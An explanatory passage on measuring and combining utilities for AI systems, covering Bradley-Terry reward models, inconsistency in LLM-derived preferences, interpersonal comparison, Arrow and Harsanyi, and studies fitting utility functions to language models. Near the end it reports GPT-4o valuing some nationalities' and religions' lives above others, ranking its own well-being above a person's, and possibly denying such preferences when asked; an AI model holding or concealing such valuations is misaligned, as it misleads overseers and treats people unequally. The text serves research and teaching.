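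Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, ask how uneven the steps are in practice. They express the unevenness as a number C from 0, for equal steps, to 1, if a single step covers the whole range:

C = (standard deviation of the step sizes) / (largest standard deviation possible)

The village example, with six full steps and four half steps, has a C of about 0.1. In an online survey, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked about 1,100 people in Britain and the United States to set sliders to show how far apart they thought the answers from 0 to 10 were. After checks and adjustments, the average C was 0.17, and about 36 per cent of people said they meant the steps to be equal. Other methods mostly gave a C of 0.12 to 0.17. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then reported their actual height, so the team could compare the two.

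Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the analyses of life satisfaction and happiness in 73 economics papers, which contain 28,522 estimates. If the steps could be any size, they could reverse the direction of about 60 per cent of the estimates. With a C between 0.15 and 0.20, they could reverse 25 per cent. In that range, they could reverse almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. So Bond and Lang seem right that the problem is general, but most well-supported findings about what makes people more or less satisfied still hold.

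The sizes of the effects are less certain. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the income needed to make up for unemployment could vary substantially even with a plausible C. If a machine had to divide a budget between job creation and cash payments, the estimates would show that both help, but they might not show which helps more per pound. Their analysis also leaves out differences in how people use the scale, and Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected the assumption that different groups use it in the same way.

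### Scores from choices between replies

Developers who train language models on human judgements seldom ask for gambles. They typically show a rater two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. To turn the choices into scores for a reward model, they commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

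Here r(x) and r(y) are the scores of the two replies, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If the scores are equal, raters choose each reply half the time. A reply that scores 1 point higher wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88 per cent.

Suppose raters compare each pair of replies A, B and C 100 times. They choose A over B 80 times and B over C 70 times. With B's score set to 0, the formula gives A a score of log(80/20) = 1.39 and C a score of −log(70/30) = −0.85, using natural logarithms. It then predicts that A will beat C about 90 times in 100. If A beats C only 75 times, no set of scores fits all three results. The usual solution is to choose the scores that make the full set of choices most probable, which are about 0.99 for A, 0 for B and −0.53 for C.

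| Comparison | Raters' choices | Predicted by the fitted scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 80 | 73 |
| B over C | 70 | 63 |
| A over C | 75 | 82 |

A reward model works the same way, except that a network computes each score from the text of the prompt and reply. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The network can then score replies that nobody has compared.

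The formula assumes that how often raters disagree depends only on the gap between the scores. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. If 99 raters in 100 prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, the gap is log(99) = 4.6. If a reply contains a dangerous error that most raters miss, so that only 60 in 100 prefer the safe version, the gap is 0.4, and the dangerous error counts for less than a tenth as much as the spelling mistake.

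The formula also gives every rater the same underlying scores and treats disagreement as random noise. If 60 raters always want formal replies and 40 always want casual ones, it represents them as one person with a slight preference for formality. It also assumes that a reply's score doesn't depend on which reply it appears beside, which one the rater reads first, or how tired the rater is.

A less obvious problem with using these scores as utilities is that raters choose between finished replies, never between gambles, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply to their choices. By the fitted scores, an even chance of A or C is worth 0.23, which is better than getting B for certain, but no rater has expressed that preference. Reinforcement learning nevertheless trains a model to maximise its average reward, and if the scores are wrong, harder training can make the results worse.

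### Asking a language model what somebody wants

Some systems ask the user only for a short description of what she wants. They then ask a language model to estimate how much she would pay for each option, fit a utility function to the answers and choose the option with the highest utility. This only makes sense if one utility function can reproduce the answers, a condition that Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*.

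Researchers gave six models short descriptions of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, such as a low fare or a quick journey. They asked each model for the most the person would pay for an item. They also gave it two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. They assumed that the utility of an offer is the item's value in dollars minus its price, and assumed nothing else about the values.

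Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $300 for flight X and $380 for flight Y. If X costs $220 and Y costs $260, X leaves her $80 better off and Y leaves her $120 better off. When asked to compare the two flights, the model should therefore answer that Y could cost $40 more before she was indifferent between them. If it instead answers that Y would have to be $10 cheaper, the separate valuations favour Y but the direct comparison favours X.

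Ford and colleagues ran this check on 48 pairs of offers per model. They also compared the direct answer for a pair with the sum of the answers along a route through a third offer. In an overall test, they found the item values that best fitted all the answers and measured the error that remained. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, so that chance variation wouldn't look like inconsistency. The table shows the remaining error as a percentage of the average price and the results of the check on pairs.

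| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Pairs where the two methods clearly differed | Pairs where they clearly favoured opposite offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
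| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The overall test covered nine combinations of product and user description. It rejected the hypothesis of a single utility function in all nine for five of the models, and in four for Qwen. Qwen's errors were among the largest, so it doesn't look more consistent than the others. Its answers probably varied so much from one call to the next that inconsistency was hard to distinguish from chance.

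Going through a third offer caused less trouble. The direct answer clearly differed from the sum in 6 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but the two rarely favoured different offers. In a small extra test, every model had larger average errors when a change was split into 8 or 16 steps than when it was split into two.

The hotel results may exaggerate the problem. The rooms ranged from half a star to five stars and the prices from $100 to $1,000 a night, yet only three item values had to account for all the answers. The assumption about money is also least plausible for hotels. Somebody with $600 to spend may value a five-star room highly but be unable to pay $1,000 for it, so her answers could be sensible and still fail the test. This explanation is less convincing for flights, where the errors were small in dollars but the two methods clearly favoured opposite flights in 5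 of 18 pairs for Claude Opus 4.8.

For an agent that books travel, the size of the error matters more than the failed test. The average error for flights was between $8 and $18, depending on the model. An error of that size probably doesn't matter if one flight looks $150 better than another, but if the advantage is only $10, the wording of the question may have decided the choice. For hotels, the errors were over $100 for every model. An agent could ask both kinds of question and check with the user when the answers disagree. Ford and colleagues advise designers to confirm a model's judgements with real people where possible, and to run the test on their own products before relying on it.

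A model could pass the test without understanding the user. A model that valued every flight at $200 and gave matching answers to all the other questions would be perfectly consistent, even if the user would pay twice as much to arrive by lunchtime. Ford and colleagues used no human data, so they can't tell which of a model's conflicting answers is closer to what the person wants. They propose putting the same questions to people, though people's stated prices are also known to shift with how a question is framed.

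## Comparing and adding utilities across people

Someone's choices between gambles leave the zero and unit of her utility scale arbitrary. If a machine adds utilities across people, the option with the highest total can therefore depend on which units it uses for each person. Suppose option X gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, while option Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 0.8. The totals are 1 and 0.8, so the machine should choose X. But doubling all of Ben's utilities fits his choices equally well. Y then gives him 1.6, so the machine should choose Y, although nothing about Ann, Ben or the options has changed.

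To add people's utilities, the machine needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about how Ann's gain compares with Ben's. JEREMY's designers made this judgement when they rated everybody's pleasure on the same five-grade scale.

### Can anyone compare two people's gains?

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins denied that comparisons of utility between people could be scientific. He accepted that people make them all the time, but he thought no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. On his view, an economist could predict that a tax would make Ann poorer and Ben richer, but she would be making a value judgement if she added that Ben gained more utility than Ann lost. Kenneth Arrow agreed in 1951, writing that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. He was more accommodating by 1978, when he adopted the utilitarians'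 viewpoint for the purposes of a paper, as Manski (2025) points out in *What is the general Welfare?*.

John Harsanyi, another economist, replied in the 1950s that people can compare utilities by imagining themselves in one another's positions. An observer who wants to compare X and Y imagines having an equal chance of being Ann or Ben, with that person's tastes, health and upbringing, and asks which option she would prefer. This puts all the utilities on her own scale. If her preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, she will choose the option with the higher average utility.

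Another observer might imagine the same lives and rank them differently. Harsanyi thought that people's tastes have causes, and that observers who fully understood those causes would rank the lives the same way. This is a guess, because no psychological theory yet explains tastes that fully. Until one does, a machine that used one observer's comparisons would be using that observer's values, as Robbins would have expected.

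### Rules that fix a common scale

Designers can adopt a rule instead of asking an observer. The equal-range rule gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and her best option 1. This gives everyone an equal say, but it can fail to reflect how much each person has at stake. With only two options, the rule amounts to a majority vote, since everyone gains 1 if her favourite wins. If Ann would lose her home under Y and Ben slightly prefers Y's colour scheme, the two options tie.

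With three or more options, the result can depend on an option that nobody will choose. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with costs, where lower is better. Two people have costs of 2 and 4 under option x, 4 and 2 under y, and 3 and 3 under z. Each person's costs have a range of 2, so x and y tie when costs are divided by that range and added. If only the costs of z change, to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6. The rescaled total is then 1.33 for x and 1.67 for y, so x wins. A person could therefore influence the choice between x and y by misreporting her cost for z.

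The equal-variance rule divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. The rule uses all the options instead of only the best and worst, but irrelevant options can still change which one wins. Suppose Ann rates X at 1 and Y at 0, and Ben rates X at 0 and Y at 1, so the two options tie. If a third option gets 0 from Ann and 0.5 from Ben, the standard deviations are 0.47 and 0.41, and Y wins by 2.4 to 2.1. If the third option instead gets 0.5 from Ann and 0 from Ben, X wins by the same margin.

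### A unit that everyone shares

Arrow said in a 1987 interview that he had no objection to adding utilities "if there's something to add". In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) try to define what could be added. They call people's utilities comparable if some change in the world raises everyone's utility by the same amount, wherever each person starts from.

Suppose a village can change its daily hours of electricity, h, and the quality of its water, w. Ann's utility is h + w and Ben's is h + 4w. An extra hour of electricity always adds 1 to both, so the hour is a common unit. In general, write φ_t(x) for the state that results from adding t units of a shared good to state x. The good is a common unit if

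u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t, for every person and every feasible x and t

If somebody doubled Ben's numbers, an extra hour of electricity would add 2 to his utility and only 1 to Ann's, so the hour would no longer be a common unit. A stranger common unit would still exist, because 7/6 of an hour more electricity together with water 1/6 of a unit worse would add 1 to both utilities. For people choosing between lotteries, the shared good might be a shift of probability from bad prizes to good ones rather than a physical good.

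This gives a planner a consistent way to add utilities, but it doesn't show that an hour of electricity does Ann and Ben equal good. Caradonna and Raines say they make no claim about what people feel. Every improvement in the village might make Ben twice as happy as it makes Ann, and none of his choices would show it.

There may also be several common units. If the village measures utility in water quality, Ann's utility is still h + w, but Ben's becomes h/4 + w. Consider a plan that cuts electricity by two hours a day and improves the water by one unit. Measured in hours, Ann loses 1 and Ben gains 2, a total gain of 1, so the village should go ahead. Measured in water, Ann loses 1 and Ben gains only 0.5, a total loss of 0.5, so it shouldn't. Caradonna and Raines accept that the planner then needs further economic or moral reasons to choose a unit.

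Sometimes no common unit exists. If three selfish people must divide all of a fixed sum of money among themselves, no change to the division benefits all three, so nothing can raise all their utilities by the same amount. The proposal therefore can't help with this common kind of conflict.

### Harsanyi's reason for adding

Even if Ann's and Ben's utilities are comparable, it doesn't follow that a machine should add them. It could multiply them, or look only at whoever is worse off. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 gives a reason for adding. Suppose that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities (apart from an arbitrary constant):

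V = w_1 × U_1 + w_2 × U_2 + … + w_n × U_n

To see why, write (1, 0) for an outcome that gives Ann 1 and Ben 0. Let society's utility be 0 for (0, 0), a for (1, 0) and b for (0, 1). A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each person an expected utility of 0.5 and is worth (a + b)/2 to society. A coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) also gives each person 0.5. Both people are indifferent between the two coin tosses, so society must be too, which makes (1, 1) worth a + b. The same argument with other mixtures shows that society's utility is always a times Ann's utility plus b times Ben's.

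Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) rely on this theorem in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* when they consider only weighted sums as objectives for AI systems. But the theorem doesn't supply the weights. If we double every number on Ben's utility scale, we can halve his weight and still represent the same social preference, so someone has to decide how much his gains count.

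Some economists also doubt that society's preferences should satisfy the axioms. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 on grounds of fairness. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. If society is indifferent about which of them gets it, the independence axiom implies that society is also indifferent between choosing a patient directly and tossing a coin. But many people think the coin toss is fairer. Manski lists American policies that treat people equally beforehand but not afterwards, such as random tax audits and the Vietnam draft lottery. A defender of the theorem can answer that being treated unfairly is part of the outcome and should already be counted in people's utilities.

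Amartya Sen and, later, John Weymark raised a different objection, that the U in the theorem may not measure how well off people are. It only represents their choices between gambles, and as we saw, cautious patients can give an illness a different utility from bold ones even if it is equally bad for both. Suppose everyone is cautious, so that the utility revealed by each person's gambles is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives Ann a well-being of 100 and Ben 0, and another gives them 36 each. Total well-being is higher under the first policy, by 100 to 72, but the sum of the utilities from gambles is higher under the second, by 12 to 10. Harsanyi's theorem would then support a rule that gives priority to the badly off, which is not utilitarianism.

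Caradonna and Raines offer a partial defence. They prove that if people's preferences between lotteries are varied enough, the only utilities that share a common unit are essentially the ones revealed by gambles and normalised logarithms of them. A planner who wants a common unit therefore has few other utilities to add. But their proof doesn't show that either kind of utility measures well-being, which was Sen and Weymark's question.

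### What Arrow's theorem leaves out

Arrow's own theorem, from 1951, is about rules that turn people's rankings of the options into a ranking for society. He proved that with three or more options, no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings and always produces a consistent ranking.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does society.
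- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If Ann ranks the options A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Arrow's rules use no information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, or about how one person's gains or position compare with another's. Hall and colleagues cite a proof that Arrow's other conditions still lead to a dictator when each person has her own cardinal scale and nobody can compare the scales. Measuring each person's utility more precisely, for instance with a better standard gamble, therefore doesn't help, but Sen showed that comparing utilities between people does.

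The next table shows three options and three ways to combine Ann's and Ben's utilities. Each utility is a gain over what that person would have without an agreement.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Worse-off person | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 12 | 1 | **13** | 1 | 12 |
| Q | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 | **32** |
| R | 5 | 5 | 10 | **5** | 25 |

Adding the utilities selects P, giving priority to the worse-off person selects R, and multiplying the utilities selects Q. If Ben's scale is doubled, all three rules select Q. Only the product rule is guaranteed to select the same option after such a change, because doubling one person's scale doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. The product rule therefore suits cases in which nobody can compare the scales, though people still have to agree on the starting point from which to measure gains.

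The rules therefore depend on how much anyone can compare. Hall and colleagues match them up as follows.

| What anyone can compare across people | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, though each person has a cardinal scale | Product of gains, if Arrow's third condition is relaxed to allow a fixed benchmark |
| Who is worse off | Priority to the worst off, if the rule must also favour reducing inequality |
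| The sizes of gains and losses | Sum, with or without weights |
| Both | Average, with an adjustment for inequality |

Caradonna and Raines prove a similar result for utilities with a common unit. A planner who uses only the comparisons that the unit provides, treats everyone alike and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions must add the utilities. They also show that the sum of utilities from gambles, the equal-range rule and the product of utilities (which gives the same ranking as a sum of logarithms) all add comparable utilities, but in different units. Planners who all add utilities can therefore still rank options differently, depending on the unit they choose.

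### Sums and the worst off

Adding utilities gives the same total whether two people have 9 and 1 or 5 and 5. Card and Smith regard this as one of the fundamental difficulties with utilitarianism, and note that most solutions undermine its simplicity. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. Like Harsanyi, he imagined people choosing a society without knowing who they would be in it. But he thought they would protect themselves against the worst position, while Harsanyi thought they would maximise average utility. They disagree mainly about how someone should choose when she has no idea of her chances of ending up in each position.

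In practice, maximising total utility and giving strict priority to the worst off often lead to the same choice, because an extra pound usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. If utility is the logarithm of income, £1,000 adds nearly ten times as much utility for someone who has £10,000 as for someone who has £100,000. Card and Smith conclude that consequentialists should direct their efforts towards those who are worst off. The two rules disagree when those people are hard to help. If a hospital could spend the same money on slightly relieving its sickest patient or curing fifty others, maximising total utility would favour curing the fifty, while strict priority for the worst off would favour treating the sickest patient.

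Computer scientists often use narrower tests of fairness. One requires a bank's system to approve the same share of applicants in each group, and another requires it to approve the same share of those in each group who would repay. Card and Smith object that such tests count only the people directly subject to the decision, look only at immediate results and treat one statistic as all that matters. Equal approval rates don't show whether a loan pays for an education or leads to financial ruin.

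Different kinds of equality can also be incompatible. Manski gives the example of a treatment that works better for some groups than for others. If it cures 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, treating both at the same rate will leave a larger share of the second group ill. To cure equal shares, doctors would have to treat the second group at twice the rate. To compare the results of the two policies, a consequentialist needs a view on how much inequality matters.

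### When the number of people changes

With a fixed population, the outcome with the highest total utility also has the highest average. This may not be true when an action affects how many people will exist, as with the bednets that Greaves discusses. For example, 100 people with a utility of 80 each have a total of 8,000, while 10,000 people with a utility of 1 each have a total of 10,000. A machine that maximised the total would choose the larger population, even though those people's lives would be barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

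Maximising the average avoids that result but leads to others that seem at least as bad. If 100 people have terrible lives at −10, adding 100 more people at −5 raises the average to −7.5. A machine that maximised the average would therefore create people whose lives were full of suffering.

The total also requires a meaningful zero if the machine can affect how many people exist. When the same people exist whatever it does, adding 5 to everyone's utility doesn't change which action has the highest total. But if the machine could create an extra person with a utility of −2, adding 5 would make her utility 3, so creating her would raise the total instead of lowering it. Someone has to decide how good a life must be to count as worth living and set the zero there, because choices between gambles don't determine it.

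Parfit also showed that the problem isn't limited to these two formulas. Start with 100 people at 80. Adding another 100 people at 40, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new lives are good. Moving all 200 people to 65 then seems an improvement, because it raises the total from 12,000 to 13,000 and removes the inequality. So 200 people at 65 seem better than 100 at 80. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population at 1. Anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion has to reject one of the steps, or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. Philosophers have since proved several impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy all the conditions on a short, plausible list.

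In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Peter Eckersley applied these theorems to AI. He argued that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an exact objective function, because any such function will violate some strong ethical intuition. He suggested giving it an uncertain objective instead, so that it could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or assign probabilities to several complete rankings. He also proved lower limits on how much uncertainty the theorems require.

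An uncertain objective would make a machine more likely to stop and ask when people's intuitions conflict, but the machine would still need a rule for cases where nobody has time to answer. The theorems only show that every exact objective goes wrong in some cases, and a hospital's scheduling system may never face those cases.

### What pooled ratings decide

Developers who train language models on human judgements rarely discuss how to compare utilities across people, but their methods still combine people's preferences. They usually pool comparisons from many raters and fit one set of scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats disagreement as noise. Wojtowicz and colleagues say this largely avoids the question of how to reconcile people who disagree.

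A reply's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bradley-Terry training ranks replies exactly by their Borda scores, given unlimited data and a separate score for each reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed out in 2023 that this holds even if the raters differ in ways the developer can't see.

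Suppose 60 raters rank three replies A, B, C and another 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Raters who prefer it to each alternative | Borda score | Fitted Bradley-Terry score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% (over B), 60% (over C) | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% (over A), 100% (over C) | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% (over A), 0% (over B) | 0.2 | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other replies, but B gets the highest score. Training therefore favours the reply that nobody ranks last. This may be the right result. If the 40 raters find A offensive and the other 60 only slightly prefer it, B is better by most standards. But A is better if the 60 care a great deal and the 40 hardly at all. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same answer. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that Borda's rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones.

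Decisions that look purely technical can also change which reply wins. Reply C is a candidate only because a language model happened to generate it, and without it A would win by 60 to 40. The survey describes a related problem: language models tend to produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings, and adding some of these near-copies to the comparisons can change the scores of all the replies. Giving less weight to replies that resemble many others fixes this, but someone must first decide how to measure similarity.

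To remove noise, many developers also replace the raters' choices for each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. This changes the voting system, because the scores then rank replies by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins instead of B.

Real reward models can do worse than either rule. They score all replies with one network, so changing one score affects others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear reward model can rank one reply below another that every rater likes less, a mistake that every standard voting rule avoids.

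### How much pooling can lose

A utilitarian would want training to favour the reply with the highest average utility, but pooled comparisons can't always identify it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show this with two groups. Suppose 70 per cent of people gain 1 unit of utility from a new option and 30 per cent lose 10. The average effect is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses the option 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does. Overall, people choose it about 51 per cent of the time, so training gives it a positive score. Increasing the second group's loss to 1,000 would hardly change the data, because they already reject the option almost every time.

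Social choice theorists call the worst possible loss of this kind distortion. To calculate it, they consider every set of utilities between 0 and 1 that people could have, given the comparisons. For each set, they divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility that the trained model provides. The distortion is the largest of these ratios. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, people get a third of the average utility they could have had.

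Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved limits on distortion, which the survey reports. They assume that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to her own utilities and with the difference between them multiplied by η (the Greek letter eta). The larger η is, the more sharply choices respond to differences in utility. With η = 10, raters choose a reply that is 0.1 better for them 73 per cent of the time, and one that is 0.5 better 99 per cent of the time. If there are at least three replies and training puts no limit on how far the model moves from its starting point, the worst-case distortion D of standard training satisfies

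(1 − o(1)) × η ≤ D ≤ O(η²)

Here o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as η grows, and O(η²) means that D grows no faster than a constant times η². So for large η, the worst-case loss is at least a factor of about η. If each rater makes only one comparison, even the best possible method has a worst-case distortion of at least (½ + o(1)) × η.

Sharper choices allow greater losses because, when η is large, a rater who gains 0.5 from the better reply and a rater who gains 1 both choose it almost every time, so their choices look nearly the same in the data.

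Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower limit of about η/2. It drops the scores and trains the model to produce replies that people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival. In the example with A, B and C, it would always choose A. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, it produces a mixture of replies. These guarantees cover only the worst case, so they don't show which method does better with ordinary raters.

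### Better questions and different rules

Developers could also ask each rater for more than one comparison. If people split evenly between two replies, they may all be indifferent, or half of them may feel strongly each way. A second comparison from each rater can separate these cases, because indifferent raters who answer the same question twice will often contradict themselves. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the range of preferences in the population. A developer could then maximise any objective she chose, including one that favours the worse off.

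Aouad and colleagues keep the usual data and change how training uses them. Instead of fitting the probabilities of the raters' choices, their sign estimator only counts how often the reply with the higher score is the one the rater chose. It relies on an assumption that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that somebody who likes a reply much more than average is balanced by somebody who likes it much less. In that case

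sign(ū(x) − ū(y)) = sign(P(x chosen over y) − ½)

where ū is the average utility. In words, the majority always chooses the reply with the higher average utility, so a method that learns which reply the majority prefers also learns which is better on average.

The team tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of replies, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one reply to the other. The team calculated each person's utilities from these estimates and checked how well each training method recovered the average. They measured the error as the angle between the learned preferences and the true average, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation.

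| Measure | Standard training | Sign estimator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle from the true average | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 12–13% | about 8% |

The simulated population didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator seems to tolerate some departure from it. The estimator also did better than a method that sorted users into two, three or five groups, even though that method could use information about who had made each choice. But a large departure from symmetry would make the estimator fail. In the example with a 70 per cent majority, 51 per cent of choices favour the harmful option, so the estimator would select it.

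The "true average" in this test also depends on comparing utilities across people. Aouad and colleagues assume that everybody's choices contain the same amount of randomness, and use that randomness as the common unit. Somebody who answers decisively therefore gets larger utilities than somebody who hesitates, and has more influence on the average. But the hesitant person may care just as much and find the replies hard to judge.

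Wojtowicz and colleagues propose keeping each person's preferences separate and having the designer openly choose the rule for combining them. For instance, a system could maximise a weighted sum of utilities while limiting how much any person or group may lose. A special case of this rule gives priority to the worst-off person. They illustrate such rules with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems.

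If people know that a system adds up the utilities they report, they have a reason to exaggerate. Ben could get his way over Y by doubling his numbers. Picking a person at random and doing what she prefers removes this incentive, since nobody can gain by lying about what she wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give everyone the same expected utility as this lottery. But the lottery ignores how much people care, so someone with a mild preference is as likely to decide the matter as someone whose life depends on it.

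## Whether language models' choices reveal a utility function

Researchers can also ask a language model what it would choose, using the same questions that measure people's utilities. If the model acted on a stable utility function, an observer who measured that function and knew what the model expected each action to cause could work out which action it would take, and so determine P(a given m).

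Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that large models choose as if they had a utility function, and that the fit improves as models get larger. Later studies tested whether the function predicts anything besides answers to more questions of the same kind.

### From forced choices to a utility scale

The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 18 open and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the options, because some models tend to pick one letter. In this research, a model "prefers" the outcome it picks more often.

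Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the team asked about only some of them, mostly pairs whose utilities looked close. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats an outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

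where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should pick x 84 per cent of the time. If both variances are 2, the fraction is 0.5 and the figure falls to 69 per cent. A program looks for the means and variances that best fit all the choices. The formula is a close relative of Bradley and Terry's, and here too the unit of utility comes from how consistently the chooser chooses.

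A model that always answers "A" picks x when x is labelled A and y when y is labelled A, so combining the two orders gives an even split. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as the model's way of expressing indifference, and found that the utilities fitted better when they combined the two orders. But combining them would also improve the fit if the model simply had a bias towards one letter that showed only when the options were close.

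### How coherent the choices are

A model's preferences form a cycle if it picks x over y, y over z and z over x. No utility function can represent a cycle. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

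Many of the triples are easy to rank, which makes the low rate of cycles less impressive. Any model that had absorbed ordinary opinion from its training text would put a fall in global poverty above a kayak and a kayak above an asteroid strike. A low rate of cycles shows that a ranking exists, but not where it came from or what else it affects.

The team also tested whether the models' choices fit expected utility. It added lotteries to the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and checked whether the utility fitted to each lottery matched its expected utility. This test is harder to pass by accident because the Thurstonian formula doesn't force the two to match. The average gap between them shrank as models grew, even for events whose probabilities the models had to estimate themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly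 the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

The results for money are more confusing. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, a 2026 study that included a stock-trading task, found that models picked the option with the higher expected value at least 99 per cent of the time in most conditions. But when models rated gains and losses one at a time, each extra dollar counted for less than the last, and losses counted for more than gains. When they rated all the amounts together, the ratings were almost proportional to the money. As with patients and the standard gamble, the utility function depends on how the researcher asks.

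Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The utilities carry over to some open-ended questions, but a forecaster who relied on them could still be wrong more than a third of the time.

### Exchange rates between lives

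The most widely discussed results concern how models trade one group's lives against another's. The team measured the utility of outcomes involving different numbers N of people in a group X, and fitted a curve to each group:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

The exchange rate is the number of people in one group whose lives have the same utility as a given number of lives in another. For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives one atheist life. The model's own well-being also had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o might deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

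These ratios are sensitive to small changes in the curves. If two groups have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. With a slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of 10, and a difference of 1.5 gives a rate of 20. So the finding that GPT-4o ranked these groups unequally is more reliable than the figure of 10.

The answers may also reflect assumptions about the question. For instance, a model might infer from a person's nationality how much help that person would otherwise get. That would still be a bias worth knowing about, but it would differ from a judgement that some people's lives matter less.

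### Training in a different set of preferences

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace a model's utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. A real assembly is a randomly selected group of people who deliberate on a public question. For each question, the team used Llama-3.3-70B to simulate all six citizens, taking their ages, jobs and incomes from US census records and assigning each a party at random. They then trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce how the votes split.

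The small model's agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions held back from training. Its political answers also became less one-sided. But the held-back questions probably contained few new outcomes. The whole set had 12,746 questions, each comparing two of 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average.

The share of free answers that matched the highest fitted utility fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the model mostly kept using its utilities. But the new utilities failed to predict 70 per cent of the free answers, so the experiment changed one kind of answer much more clearly than it changed what guides the free ones.

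### The same choice inside another task

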